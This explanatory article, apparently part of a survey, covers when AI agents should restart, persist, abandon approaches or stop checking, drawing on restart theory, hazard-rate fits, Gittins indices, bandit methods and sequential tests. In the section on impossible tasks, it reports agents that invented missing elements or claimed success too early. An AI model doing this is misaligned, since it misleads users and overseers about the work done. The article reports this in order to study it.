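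Restarts help most when run times are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely long runs are much more common than they would be with a constant success rate. Suppose half of all runs finish in one hour and the other half take 100. A single run takes 50.5 hours on average. An agent that restarts after every hour needs two hours on average, because each attempt has an even chance. In general, restarting after a cutoff of L gives an expected total time of

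E[min(X, L)] / P(X ≤ L)

where X is the time that one uninterrupted run would take. The numerator is the average time spent per attempt and the denominator is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The best cutoff depends on the distribution of run times, which the agent usually doesn't know. In 1993 the computer scientists Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a sequence of run lengths that works without this knowledge:

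1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each time the sequence completes two runs of the same length, it adds one run of twice that length, so it spends about the same total time on each length. By the end of the first run of length 4, for instance, it has spent four units of time on each of the lengths 1, 2 and 4. Whatever the best cutoff is, a fair share of the time goes to runs of about that length. If the best fixed cutoff takes ℓ steps on average, the sequence takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ, and no other sequence chosen without knowing the distribution can beat this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In the example above, the sequence takes about 2.2 hours.

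Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, applied the Luby sequence to a language model that repeatedly wrote and refined programs for controlling a simulated steel mill. They recorded how many iterations each of 52 runs needed to reach a given score, and used these counts to simulate restarts. The best fixed cutoff was between 12 and 24 iterations, depending on the target score. When its shortest run was five iterations, the Luby sequence needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best cutoff. When its shortest run was one iteration, it needed up to 2.8 times as many, because it used most of its iterations on runs too short to refine anything.

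The guarantee assumes that some run would eventually succeed, so an agent can't use it to decide when to give up. It also concerns the average time to success, not the chance of success within a fixed budget.

### How success varies with time

Whether agents should restart, continue or give up depends on how their chance of success changes over a run, but most of the evidence compares tasks of different lengths. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, relates an agent's success rate to the time a human expert needs for each task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

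Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these data, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call such a rate a hazard. With a constant hazard, success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

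S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The table compares constant and falling hazards for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

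| Time a person needs | Success with constant hazard | Success with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

These data can't establish that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, even though the hazard falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curves mix two effects, changes in the hazard within a task and differences between tasks. If every task had a constant hazard but some hazards were higher than others, the high-hazard tasks would fail early and the average hazard among the remaining tasks would fall. Similarly, in the give-up example, the overall chance of success in the next hour falls from 0.12 to 0.05 over seven failures, although the rate on a solvable task never changes. Separating the two effects requires repeated runs of the same task.

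*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the data about as well without a hazard, by treating task length as a difficulty rating, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's original curve. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard that rises over long runs, with performance in one agentic test collapsing within sixteen steps.

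A give-up rule also needs the chance that the agent will succeed in its next hour of work, whereas the hazard in these curves is the chance of failure per minute of human time. Some evidence on this comes from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which recorded the fewest tokens with which any observed agent succeeded on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. This minimum grew with the time a person needs for the task. Longer tasks therefore resemble the example with three hours of reading, in which early failure is only weak evidence that the task is impossible.

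Jain and Vedam measured success over time directly by running two models five times on each of seven programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source software. Each run could make up to 30 calls to the model, and a hidden test checked after every action whether the issue was fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 29 of 35 runs, always within 16 calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 24, never before the 11th call and sometimes only at the 30th. A Luna run that hadn't succeeded after 16 calls would therefore almost certainly fail, while a DeepSeek run at that point still had a good chance of success.

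They then gave Luna 60 calls on four tasks that it had failed in every earlier 30-call run. One of 20 runs succeeded, at call 17, so the extra calls produced no successes. Seventeen runs ended because the model made three invalid tool calls in a row, usually after call 30. The higher limit thus mainly gave the agent more time to make invalid calls, although 20 runs are too few to rule out an occasional late success.

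### Do restarts help coding agents?

The difference between the two models makes a fixed restart rule risky. Jain and Vedam used the recorded runs to simulate restarting after 16 calls. This raised Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, with the whole gain coming from one failed run, but lowered DeepSeek's from 68.6% to 26.3%. Luby sequences gave success rates of 46% to 67% with Luna and zero with DeepSeek, because no sequence included a run long enough for DeepSeek to finish. On twelve further tasks, the 16-call cutoff never improved Luna's results.

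A monitor that predicts failure could time restarts better, but its accuracy isn't enough to show that it helps. Suppose half of all runs would succeed without interference, and an alarm stops 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If a fresh run succeeds with probability p in the remaining budget, restarting at each alarm changes the success rate by

0.45p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

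The same monitor loses 5 percentage points if a fresh run has no chance of succeeding within the remaining budget and gains 35 if a fresh run succeeds 80% of the time.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured when runs go wrong. The study ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model succeeded in all eight runs on 77 tasks and in none on 28. Those 28 tasks account for more than half of the failed runs, and restarting could do little to prevent those failures.

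For tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, researchers resumed 47 failed runs from many points and recorded how often the agent then succeeded. The largest drop in this success rate typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The cause was usually a wrong diagnosis. The researchers estimated that restarting at the point where a fresh run became clearly better would raise success on these tasks from 44% to 57%, provided the agent never restarted a run that was going to succeed. In 240 real restarts from such points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. Always restarting at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by 7 points, and restarting where a language-model judge saw the first mistake would have lowered it by 3 to 8 points. Finding the good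 restart points took over 300 resumed runs for each failure, so the result shows how much an agent could gain from knowing when to restart, but doesn't provide a practical way to know.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to raise an alarm when an agent's recent steps suggested it would fail. When the alarm was set to a level that stopped about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting the same model from scratch barely changed its success rate, from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect and reuse the old run's edits, the rate was 71.8%. Both kinds of restart followed the same alarms, so the five-point difference comes from access to those edits. A less sensitive alarm, used without restarts, stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded and saved 15–20% of tokens across four models.

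An agent that retries a task may benefit from its saved work, but keeping the earlier conversation could do harm. Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that an agent repeats its mistakes because failed attempts stay in its context, the text the model reads before each step. Yang cites a published coding result in which the success rate was 76.1% with one attempt and 81.2% with three. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate with three would be 98.6%. Yang concludes that the success rate falls to 11% after a first failure, and recommends clearing the context.

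But the same two figures fit a model with no contamination, in which 81% of the tasks are solvable and each attempt at a solvable task succeeds 94% of the time. If so, clearing the context would make no difference. Yang's other examples support this explanation because they show a similar shortfall for agents that started each attempt afresh. Jain and Vedam tested a related remedy, discarding the conversation after repeated invalid tool calls but keeping the files. None of the 20 runs with this reset succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%.

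### Recognising an impossible task

An agent can sometimes tell that a task is impossible without first failing at it for hours. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 impossible tasks by removing the tools that every successful model had used. Human reviewers examined 283 of them and agreed that 95% were impossible. The researchers instructed each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't.

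The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, on 73.9%. Customer-service tasks with many turns were especially hard, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99% of them. Runs that continued and failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks but continued on 55% of the impossible ones, so ability to do the tasks didn't guarantee good judgement about when to stop.

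Some of the continued runs may not have been mistakes. Of 100 correct answers that Cheng and colleagues checked, the models gave 91 without calling any of the required tools, perhaps because they had memorized the public benchmarks. For each model, the paper counts as many correct answers as tasks on which the model continued. That would mean none of these runs failed, but the paper also reports the cost of failed runs, so it is unclear how many continued runs failed.

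Having one model plan the task and another carry it out helped, and the best pair continued on only 2.6% of the impossible tasks. Changing the planner made much more difference than changing the executor, probably because the planner must list the tools it needs before the executor uses them. A low continuation rate is useful only if the agents still attempt feasible tasks, since a model that always stopped would have a rate of zero.

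An agent that notices an obstacle may still not stop. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that kept going even when their context clearly showed that the goal was unachievable. Some of them invented missing elements or reported success too early.

A feasibility check can also justify more persistence. Suppose the agent in the first example begins with a free check that catches 76.5% of impossible tasks, as GPT-5.5 did, and never rejects a solvable one. A task that passes has a 0.86 chance of being solvable. The agent should then give up after 14 failed hours instead of 7, which reduces the share of solvable tasks it abandons from 21% to 4%. The value of the whole plan rises from 4.3 to 7.3. A real check would also reject some solvable tasks, which would reduce the gain.

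## When should one of several approaches be dropped?

An agent often has several approaches it could try, so whether to drop one depends on how promising the others are as well as on how well that one has worked so far. The agent also has to divide its time among them before it knows how good each one is.

How an agent should decide when to drop an approach depends on which results count. If the agent does a recurring job, such as sorting incoming bug reports, every result counts, and time spent on a poor method is a loss even if the agent learns from it. The agent should therefore aim for the best total results while it learns. If it makes several attempts at one task and delivers only the best, a poor attempt wastes only the compute it used. The agent should then aim to find the best option, either with a stated confidence or within a fixed budget. This second aim usually fits an agent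 that runs several attempts in parallel.

### The Gittins index

Suppose an agent handles a series of similar jobs, and after each job there is a 10% chance that the series ends, so it handles ten jobs on average. Each success earns 1 point. The agent's current method succeeds on 80% of jobs. A new method either always succeeds or never does, with equal probability. On the next job alone, the current method is better, with an expected 0.8 points compared with 0.5 for the new one.

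To value the new method, imagine that the agent could retire from it at any time and earn a sure s points per job from then on. Retiring at once is worth 10s. Trying the method once shows which kind it is. If it works, it earns 10 points on average over the whole stream. If it doesn't, the agent earns nothing on that job and then retires, which is worth 9s. The two choices are equally good when

10s = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9s

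which gives s = 0.91. This retirement price is the method's Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins introduced in the 1970s. He proved that an agent earns the most on average if it always uses the option with the highest index. The old method has an index of 0.8, since its success rate is known. The agent should therefore try the new method first and drop it after one failure, when its index falls to zero. This plan is worth 8.6 points, against 8 for the old method alone.

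The index is higher than the method's average of 0.5 because the agent can drop the method if it fails. This advantage shrinks when there is less work left. If the stream had an even chance of ending after each job, the index would be 0.67 and the agent should keep the old method.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) summarises the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equally attractive certain one. The reservation value of a draft is the special case in which one look reveals everything, but the index also covers approaches that take many steps. If any one of several approaches would complete a task and the agent wants to finish as soon as possible, it can work on the approach with the lowest ratio, calculated as for restarts. This ratio is the expected time up to the best cutoff divided by the chance of finishing by then.

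For example, one approach has a 30% chance of working within an hour and otherwise takes 20 hours, while another always takes six. Dividing time by the chance of success gives 1/0.3 = 3.3 hours for the first and 6 hours for the second, so the agent starts with the first. If that hasn't worked after an hour, it needs 19 more, so the agent switches to the second. With this rule, the agent finishes in 5.2 hours on average. *Re-FORC* (2025) uses a similar ratio to decide how long a language model should reason, choosing the length that uses the least compute per unit of predicted success.

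Computing an index can take a lot of computation when the agent might try an option many times before dropping it. For scores with normally distributed noise, *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) replaces this work with a table of corrections, one for each stage of testing. The index is the current estimate minus the correction for that stage. Because the corrections don't depend on the scores, a program can calculate them all in advance.

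### Where the index fails

The theorem assumes that switching has no penalty, but an agent that changes approach may have to reread files or set up new tools. Suppose each switch in the first example subtracts 0.5 points. An agent using the old method should stay with it, since that is worth 8 points and trying the new method is worth 7.9. But an agent that has already set up the new method should test it, since that is worth 8.4 points and moving to the old method is worth 7.5. The better choice depends on which method the agent is using, so the methods can't be ranked by giving each a single number.

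The index rule also requires the options to be independent, as they are in Weitzman's search problem. Suppose one of ten methods always works and the other nine never do. A diagnostic test takes up one job and reveals which method works. The test earns nothing itself, so its index is zero, and an agent that followed the indices would never run it. But running the test first is worth 9 points, while trying the methods one after another is worth only 6.5.

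The theorem can also fail if new options appear arbitrarily, as they do when an agent thinks of another approach halfway through. Scully and Terenin recommend the index as a heuristic in many such problems, because it often performs well even when it isn't optimal.

### Finding the best option with a stated confidence

Suppose an agent has written two programs and must deliver the better one, with at most a 5% chance of choosing wrongly. On randomly drawn tests, one program passes 55% of the time and the other 45%, but the agent doesn't know these rates. This is a best-arm identification problem. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) divides a solution into three rules. A sampling rule determines which program to test next, a stopping rule determines when the evidence is sufficient, and a decision rule selects the winner, here the program with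 the highest pass rate so far.

They proved a lower bound on the average number of tests. Any method that keeps the chance of error at or below δ, whatever the true averages, needs at least

T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

tests on average. The second factor is the amount of evidence needed. It equals (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ), which is close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small. T* is the number of tests per unit of evidence when the agent divides its tests among the options in the best way.

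To name the first program as the better one, the agent must rule out every case in which it isn't. The hardest case to rule out is that both programs pass 50% of tests. A single pass-or-fail result at these rates has a standard deviation σ of about 0.5. If the results were normally distributed, a test of a program whose true average is x away from the supposed one would add x²/(2σ²) units of evidence on average. Here x is half the gap, or 0.05, so each test adds 0.005 units and T* is 200. In general, for two options with normal results,

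T* = 8σ²/gap² = 8 × 0.25/0.01 = 200

Multiplying by ln(1/0.05), which is 3.0, gives about 600 tests, or 300 for each program. The exact factor of 2.65 gives 530.

Halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number from 600 to about 2,400. At the original gap, lowering the permitted error from 5% to 1% raises it only to about 920. Detecting a smaller difference between options therefore increases the number much more than requiring extra confidence does. Smaller differences are also less worth detecting, since halving the gap halves the loss from choosing the wrong program.

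### How Track-and-Stop works

With more than two options, the agent should test some more than others. If four options succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4, the best division of tests is 42%, 39%, 14% and 6%. The top two get the most tests because they are the hardest to tell apart.

These shares depend on the rates the agent is trying to learn. Track-and-Stop, Garivier and Kaufmann's method, calculates the shares from the current estimates and tests the option furthest behind its share. It also must test any option that has had fewer than about √t of the t tests so far. Otherwise, a few unlucky results could shut out a good option for the rest of the search.

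After each test, the method compares the leader with every rival. It finds the averages that best fit the data if the leader is at least as good as the rival, and those that best fit if the rival is at least as good as the leader. The stopping statistic is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. The method stops when this statistic exceeds a threshold for every rival. With K options and pass-or-fail tests, a threshold of

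ln(2t(K − 1)/δ)

keeps the chance of error below δ. The threshold rises with t to allow for the agent's repeated checks.

In the example with two programs, the statistic grows by about one unit every 200 tests, so it reaches 3 after 600. But the threshold is 10.1 by then, and the statistic doesn't reach the threshold until about 2,300 tests. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that Track-and-Stop approaches the lower bound as δ goes to zero, but that result is of little use at a δ of 5%. In their simulations, even a much lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ), was stricter than necessary, although they had no proof that it was safe. With that threshold, the example would take about 1,000 tests.

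The paper also compared Track-and-Stop with racing methods, which test all surviving options equally and drop an option once it is clearly worse than the leader. For the four options above and a permitted error of 10%, Track-and-Stop needed 4,052 tests on average, a standard racing method 9,590, and a racing method that used the new stopping statistic 4,516. Most of the reduction therefore came from a better rule for when to drop an option, and much less came from dividing the tests unequally among the options.

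If two options are equally good, a rule that requires a single winner may never stop. To avoid this, an agent can cap the number of tests or abstain from choosing. Huang, Hou and Tan (2026) studied abstaining in *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, assuming a fixed number of tests and a known prior distribution of the options' averages. Without abstention, the chance of error falls only polynomially as the number of tests grows, because most errors come from near-ties. If the agent may abstain in even a small share of cases, the chance of naming a wrong option falls exponentially.

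When results from one approach also give information about others, the Gittins theorem no longer applies, but finding the best approach can take fewer trials. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) predicts a model's missing test results from patterns in the results of many models, and corrects for errors in the predictions. Its method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard bandit method to find the best model with 95% accuracy.

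### When no option may be good enough

The best of several programs may still be useless. If the agent knows the required standard, it can test each program against it instead of ranking them. Li and Cheung (2026) study this problem in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*. The agent must either find an option whose average is above a known threshold or report that there is none, with an error probability of at most δ.

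Comparing a program with a known threshold takes fewer tests than comparing two programs, because only one average is uncertain. If a program's average is 0.1 above the threshold, confirming that it qualifies takes about 2σ²/gap² × ln(1/δ) = 150 tests, a quarter of the number needed to compare two programs that far apart. Reporting that no program qualifies takes longer, since the agent must rule out every program. With five programs that are each 0.1 below the threshold, that would take about 750 tests.

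Finding one good option can take few tests even when there are many options. According to *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019), the number of tests depends mainly on the share of options that are good and how far they are above the threshold. If half are good, the agent needs about as many tests with a thousand options as with ten. When the agent can use more than one good option, it can follow the procedure in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017), which returns each good option as soon as it is confirmed and stops when no good ones remain.

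### Successive halving

All these methods assume that an option's average score stays the same. That is reasonable for finished programs, but an attempt in progress improves as the agent works on it, so the agent has to predict from an early score how good the attempt will become.

Successive halving is a simple rule for doing this within a fixed budget. The agent gives every attempt the same amount of time, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. Each round gets the same share of the total budget, so the survivors get twice as much time in each new round. The method comes from work on best-arm identification with fixed averages, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) extended the analysis to options whose scores change over time, such as neural networks during training. With 16 approaches and 64 hours of compute, the schedule is:

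| Round | Approaches | Hours each in this round | Hours each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The winner gets 15 hours of work. Dividing the time equally would give each of the 16 approaches four hours, and running them all for 15 hours each would take 240 hours.

Successive halving can drop a slow-starting approach too early. An approach that spends its first three hours reading code has nothing to show at the first cut, after one hour, so the agent drops it, even if it would have been the best after 15 hours. The Hyperband algorithm guards against this by running successive halving several times with different numbers of starting approaches (*Hyperband*, 2016). For example, a second search could spend another 64 hours on four approaches, giving each eight hours before the first cut. That would protect the slow starter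 if it were included, but four approaches chosen at random from the 16 would include it only a quarter of the time.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, measured how well early scores predict final ones. They tested 30 harnesses with four language models on three mathematical problems. A harness is the program that runs the search for solutions and decides which earlier solutions the model should try to improve. After 10% of a run, the rank correlation between the score so far and the final score ranged from 0 to 0.47 across the 12 combinations of model and problem. After half of the run, it was above 0.70 in 11 of them.

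They then used the recorded runs to simulate different ways of allocating a budget equal to five full runs. The last column of the table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

| Strategy | Average score | Qwen3-4B, Heilbronn |
|---|---|---|
| One random harness, five full runs | 82.5% | 43.9% |
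| Simplest harness, five full runs | 84.4% | 56.1% |
| Five random harnesses, no cuts | 84.5% | 51.1% |
| Start 17, keep 1 after a quarter | 84.9% | 45.5% |
| Start 12, keep 5, then 2, then 1 | 85.8% | 52.4% |

Dropping harnesses gradually raised the average by 1.2 percentage points over running all five to the end. A single harsh cut gained less, and on the Heilbronn problem with Qwen3-4B it lost 5.6 points. A likely reason is that some runs that finished well were still behind after a quarter of their steps. With that problem and model, the simplest harness did best, so an agent that already has a good approach may do worse if it spreads its budget over weaker ones.

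### Dividing an agent's compute

Successive halving discards the work done on each dropped attempt. An agent can limit that loss by letting each new set of attempts build on the best one so far. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fork-and-Flush* on 13 research and engineering tasks, with runs of up to 107 hours. They started four copies of an agent, gave each about 6% of the compute budget, and continued only the one with the highest score. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, they split the survivor into four new copies. Each new copy kept the files but started with an empty conversation.

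On a scale from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four independent runs with the same compute. In a comparison on 11 of the tasks, splitting without clearing the conversation raised the score from 0.45 to 0.57, clearing without splitting raised it to 0.55, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Clearing the conversation did not rescue the stuck runs in Jain and Vedam's experiment, but those runs had to fix a specific bug, while these tasks had many possible solutions of varying quality.

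One split on a shape-packing task shows how the two steps can work together. Three of the four copies kept refining the existing approach, while the fourth switched to a different one and scored higher. That run finished with 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. The cuts came early, when scores may predict little, but even a weak signal is better than starting only one copy, which in effect means choosing at random.

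An alternative is to give weak attempts less compute instead of dropping them for good. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) used bandit algorithms to divide 512 model calls among ten parallel searches. One of them, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from its current belief about each search and continues the search with the highest draw. Promising searches get most of the calls, but a search with few results so far still gets some. Across eight combinations of model and task, the average score was 12.3% higher than with the strongest existing evolutionary method tested. On the Heilbronn problem with Qwen3-8B, Thompson sampling scored 0.874, while a single search that always refined its best solution scored 0.678. That difference includes the benefit of starting ten searches as well as the benefit of dividing the calls well.

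A bandit algorithm can favour one option over others only if it has information that distinguishes them. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied an agent that divides a fixed number of attempts among many tasks, with a verifier that recognises success. Each failure lowers a task's index, the score used to choose which task to try next. If the agent knows nothing else about the tasks, the one with the fewest failures always has the highest index, so the best policy is to try each unsolved task in turn. The same reasoning applies to several approaches to one task when the agent can't tell them apart.

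Dropping hopeless tasks brings a large gain when there is prior information about the tasks. Bae tested this on recorded answers to mathematics problems from Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. Trying the unsolved problems in turn solved 14% of the problems. Thompson sampling solved no more without prior information, but it solved 27% when it started from a related model's success rates on the same problems. Using difficulty ratings from stronger language models instead added at most 1.7 percentage points for the Pythia models. The gain also depends on a reliable verifier. It almost disappeared when the simulated verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers, because most of the hopeless problems left the pool after a wrong answer was accepted.

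Many systems do the opposite and give the hardest tasks the most attempts. Bae found at least 13 such methods among 221 papers. If a task has a success probability of p per attempt, adding one more to k planned attempts raises the chance of solving it by

p(1 − p)ᵏ

After k attempts at a task, one more adds most to the chance of solving it when the success rate per attempt, p, is 1/(k + 1). A sixteenth attempt is therefore worth most on a task that succeeds about 6% of the time, and almost nothing on one that is hopeless or nearly certain to be solved already. On workloads where the model failed most of the time, the best published rule that favours hard tasks achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement over an equal division, even when Bae gave it the true success rates. On easy workloads it achieved half or more, because few of the tasks were hopeless.

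## How much evidence is needed to call a run a success or a failure?

An agent that has settled on one approach still has to judge whether the run is working. In the simplest case, it chooses between two hypotheses, that the run is on track or that it is off track. Each check, such as a test of a randomly chosen part of a program, provides some evidence for one or the other, and the agent needs a rule for when it has enough evidence to choose.

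According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a US Navy captain brought a problem of this kind to Friedman and W. Allen Wallis during the Second World War, when both worked in a government statistics group at Columbia University. Abraham Wald solved it with the sequential probability ratio test, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### The running sum

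Suppose a check passes with probability 0.8 if the run is on track and 0.5 if it is off track. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a fail has a ratio of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Wald's test adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios, so each pass adds 0.47 and each fail subtracts 0.92. If the agent tolerates a 5% chance of error in each direction, it calls the run on track when the sum reaches +2.94 and off track when the sum reaches −2.94. Otherwise, it runs another check.

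A fail subtracts about as much from the sum as two passes add. Seven passes in a row bring the sum to 3.29, enough to call the run on track. Four fails in a row bring it to −3.67, enough to call the run off track.

The boundaries follow from the two error rates. Let α be the chance of calling an off-track run on track, and β the chance of a false alarm, which here means calling an on-track run off track. Let B be the likelihood ratio at the upper boundary. Every sequence of results that ends at this boundary is at least B times as probable in an on-track run as in an off-track one. The same must be true of the total probability of all these sequences, which is 1 − β for an on-track run and α for an off-track one. Therefore

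1 − β ≥ B × α

If the sum always landed exactly on the boundary, the two sides would be equal and B would be (1 − β)/α. With both error rates at 5%, that is 0.95/0.05 = 19, whose natural logarithm is 2.94. The same argument at the lower boundary gives a ratio of β/(1 − α), which is 1/19 at these error rates.

The sum usually jumps a little past the boundary, so the agent ends up with more evidence than it needs. Counting all possible sequences in the example gives actual error rates of about 3.7% for α and 3.6% for β. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) shows that α can never exceed 1/B, however far the sum overshoots, so an agent that needs a firm guarantee can use a ratio of 20 instead of 19.

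### How many checks the test takes

A result called Wald's identity gives the average length. If the checks are independent and have the same probabilities throughout, the average final sum equals the average number of checks multiplied by the average change per check. For an on-track run, the final sum is about +2.94 in 95% of cases and −2.94 in the other 5%, so

average number of checks ≈ (0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) / (0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92) = 2.65/0.193 ≈ 14

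In an off-track run, each check lowers the sum by 0.223 on average, so the test takes about 12 checks. These figures don't include the overshoot, which adds about two checks to each.

The alternative is to fix the number of checks in advance. The smallest such test that keeps both error rates at or below 5% uses 28 checks and classifies the run as on track if at least 19 pass. The table compares the two methods and includes a run that fits neither hypothesis because it passes two thirds of its checks.

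| | On track (0.8) | Off track (0.5) | In between (0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test, ignoring overshoot | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Sequential test, actual average | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| Fixed-size test | 28 | 28 | 28 |

The sequential test therefore saves about half of the checks on average, which is typical according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. The saving comes from runs where the evidence is clear early, but 8–9% of runs in the example take more than 28 checks.

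Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test with error rates no higher than this test's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their theorem assumes that the results are independent and identically distributed, that each hypothesis fully specifies their probabilities, and that the test starts between its two boundaries. Under these assumptions, lengthening the test for off-track runs cannot shorten the average test for on-track ones without raising an error rate.

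Real checks seldom meet these conditions exactly. An agent rarely knows both pass rates in advance, and several checks may fail for the same reason.

### When neither hypothesis is true

The theorem covers only runs that match one of the two hypotheses. If a run passes two thirds of its checks, the passes raise the sum about as much as the fails lower it, so the sum drifts around zero until it reaches a boundary by chance. The test classifies such a run as on track 53% of the time.

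With 5% error rates, the test is still shorter on average than the fixed-size one, but with stricter error rates it can be longer for in-between runs. At 0.1%, an in-between run would take about 110 checks on average, compared with about 86 for a fixed-size test. On-track and off-track runs would still take only about 36 and 31 checks.

The statisticians Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest average length in the worst case. Gary Lorden's answer is close to optimal when the permitted error rates are very small. It adds a third pass rate between the original two, such as 0.66 between 0.5 and 0.8. The agent calls the run on track once the results are 20 times as probable at a rate of 0.66 as at 0.5, and off track once they are 20 times as probable at 0.66 as at 0.8. With these numbers, the test always ends by the 57th check. However, it takes longer than Wald's test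 on runs that clearly fit one of the original two rates.

### Setting the boundaries by cost

Error rates of 5% are a convention, chosen without regard to how common off-track runs are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs are on track. A test with 5% error rates would stop 95 of the 100 off-track runs, but it would also stop 45 of the 900 on-track runs. About a third of the runs it stopped would be false alarms.

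*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) instead starts from the costs of sampling and of a wrong decision. When there are two possible actions and each observation costs the same, the best rule is to keep checking while the agent's probability that the run has succeeded lies between two thresholds. When that probability is close enough to 0 or 1, another check is too unlikely to change the decision to be worth its cost. The thresholds stay the same throughout the run because an agent with a given probability faces the same choices and the same odds after 50 checks as after five.

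Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, so thresholds on the belief are also boundaries on the running sum of log-likelihood ratios. The solution is therefore Wald's test again, with boundaries that depend on costs and the starting belief.

In the pass/fail example, suppose half of all runs are on track, a check subtracts 1 point and a wrong call subtracts 100. The best boundaries are then about +2.8 and −2.8, so error rates of roughly 5% are appropriate when a mistake loses as many points as a hundred checks. If calling an off-track run on track subtracted 1,000 points, perhaps because the agent would deliver broken work, the upper boundary would rise to about +5.2, and the agent should demand much stronger evidence before it delivers. The lower boundary, where the agent gives up, would hardly move.

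A different starting belief shifts both boundaries by the same amount. If 90% of runs are on track, both boundaries drop by 2.2, the logarithm of the starting odds. To be 95% sure either way, an agent should therefore stop at +0.75 or −5.14. It then takes two passes in a row to call the run on track and six fails in a row to call it off track.

### Testing whether an agent has got worse

The same test can use whole runs as observations to check whether an agent has become less reliable after a change to its prompt, tools or model. In an example from *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), the test looks for a drop in the agent's success rate from the expected 90% to 80%. It allows a 5% chance of reporting a drop that hasn't happened and a 10% chance of missing a real one. According to Bhardwaj, a fixed-size test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is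 fine and 34 if it has got worse.

These figures don't follow from the paper's own formulas, which give about 54 runs in both cases for the sequential test and 190 for the fixed-size one. The 190 comes from a formula for comparing two versions of an agent, each with an unknown success rate. Here the required rate is known, so a fixed-size test needs only about 100 runs. The sequential test therefore saves a little under half of the runs, similar to the saving in the pass/fail example.

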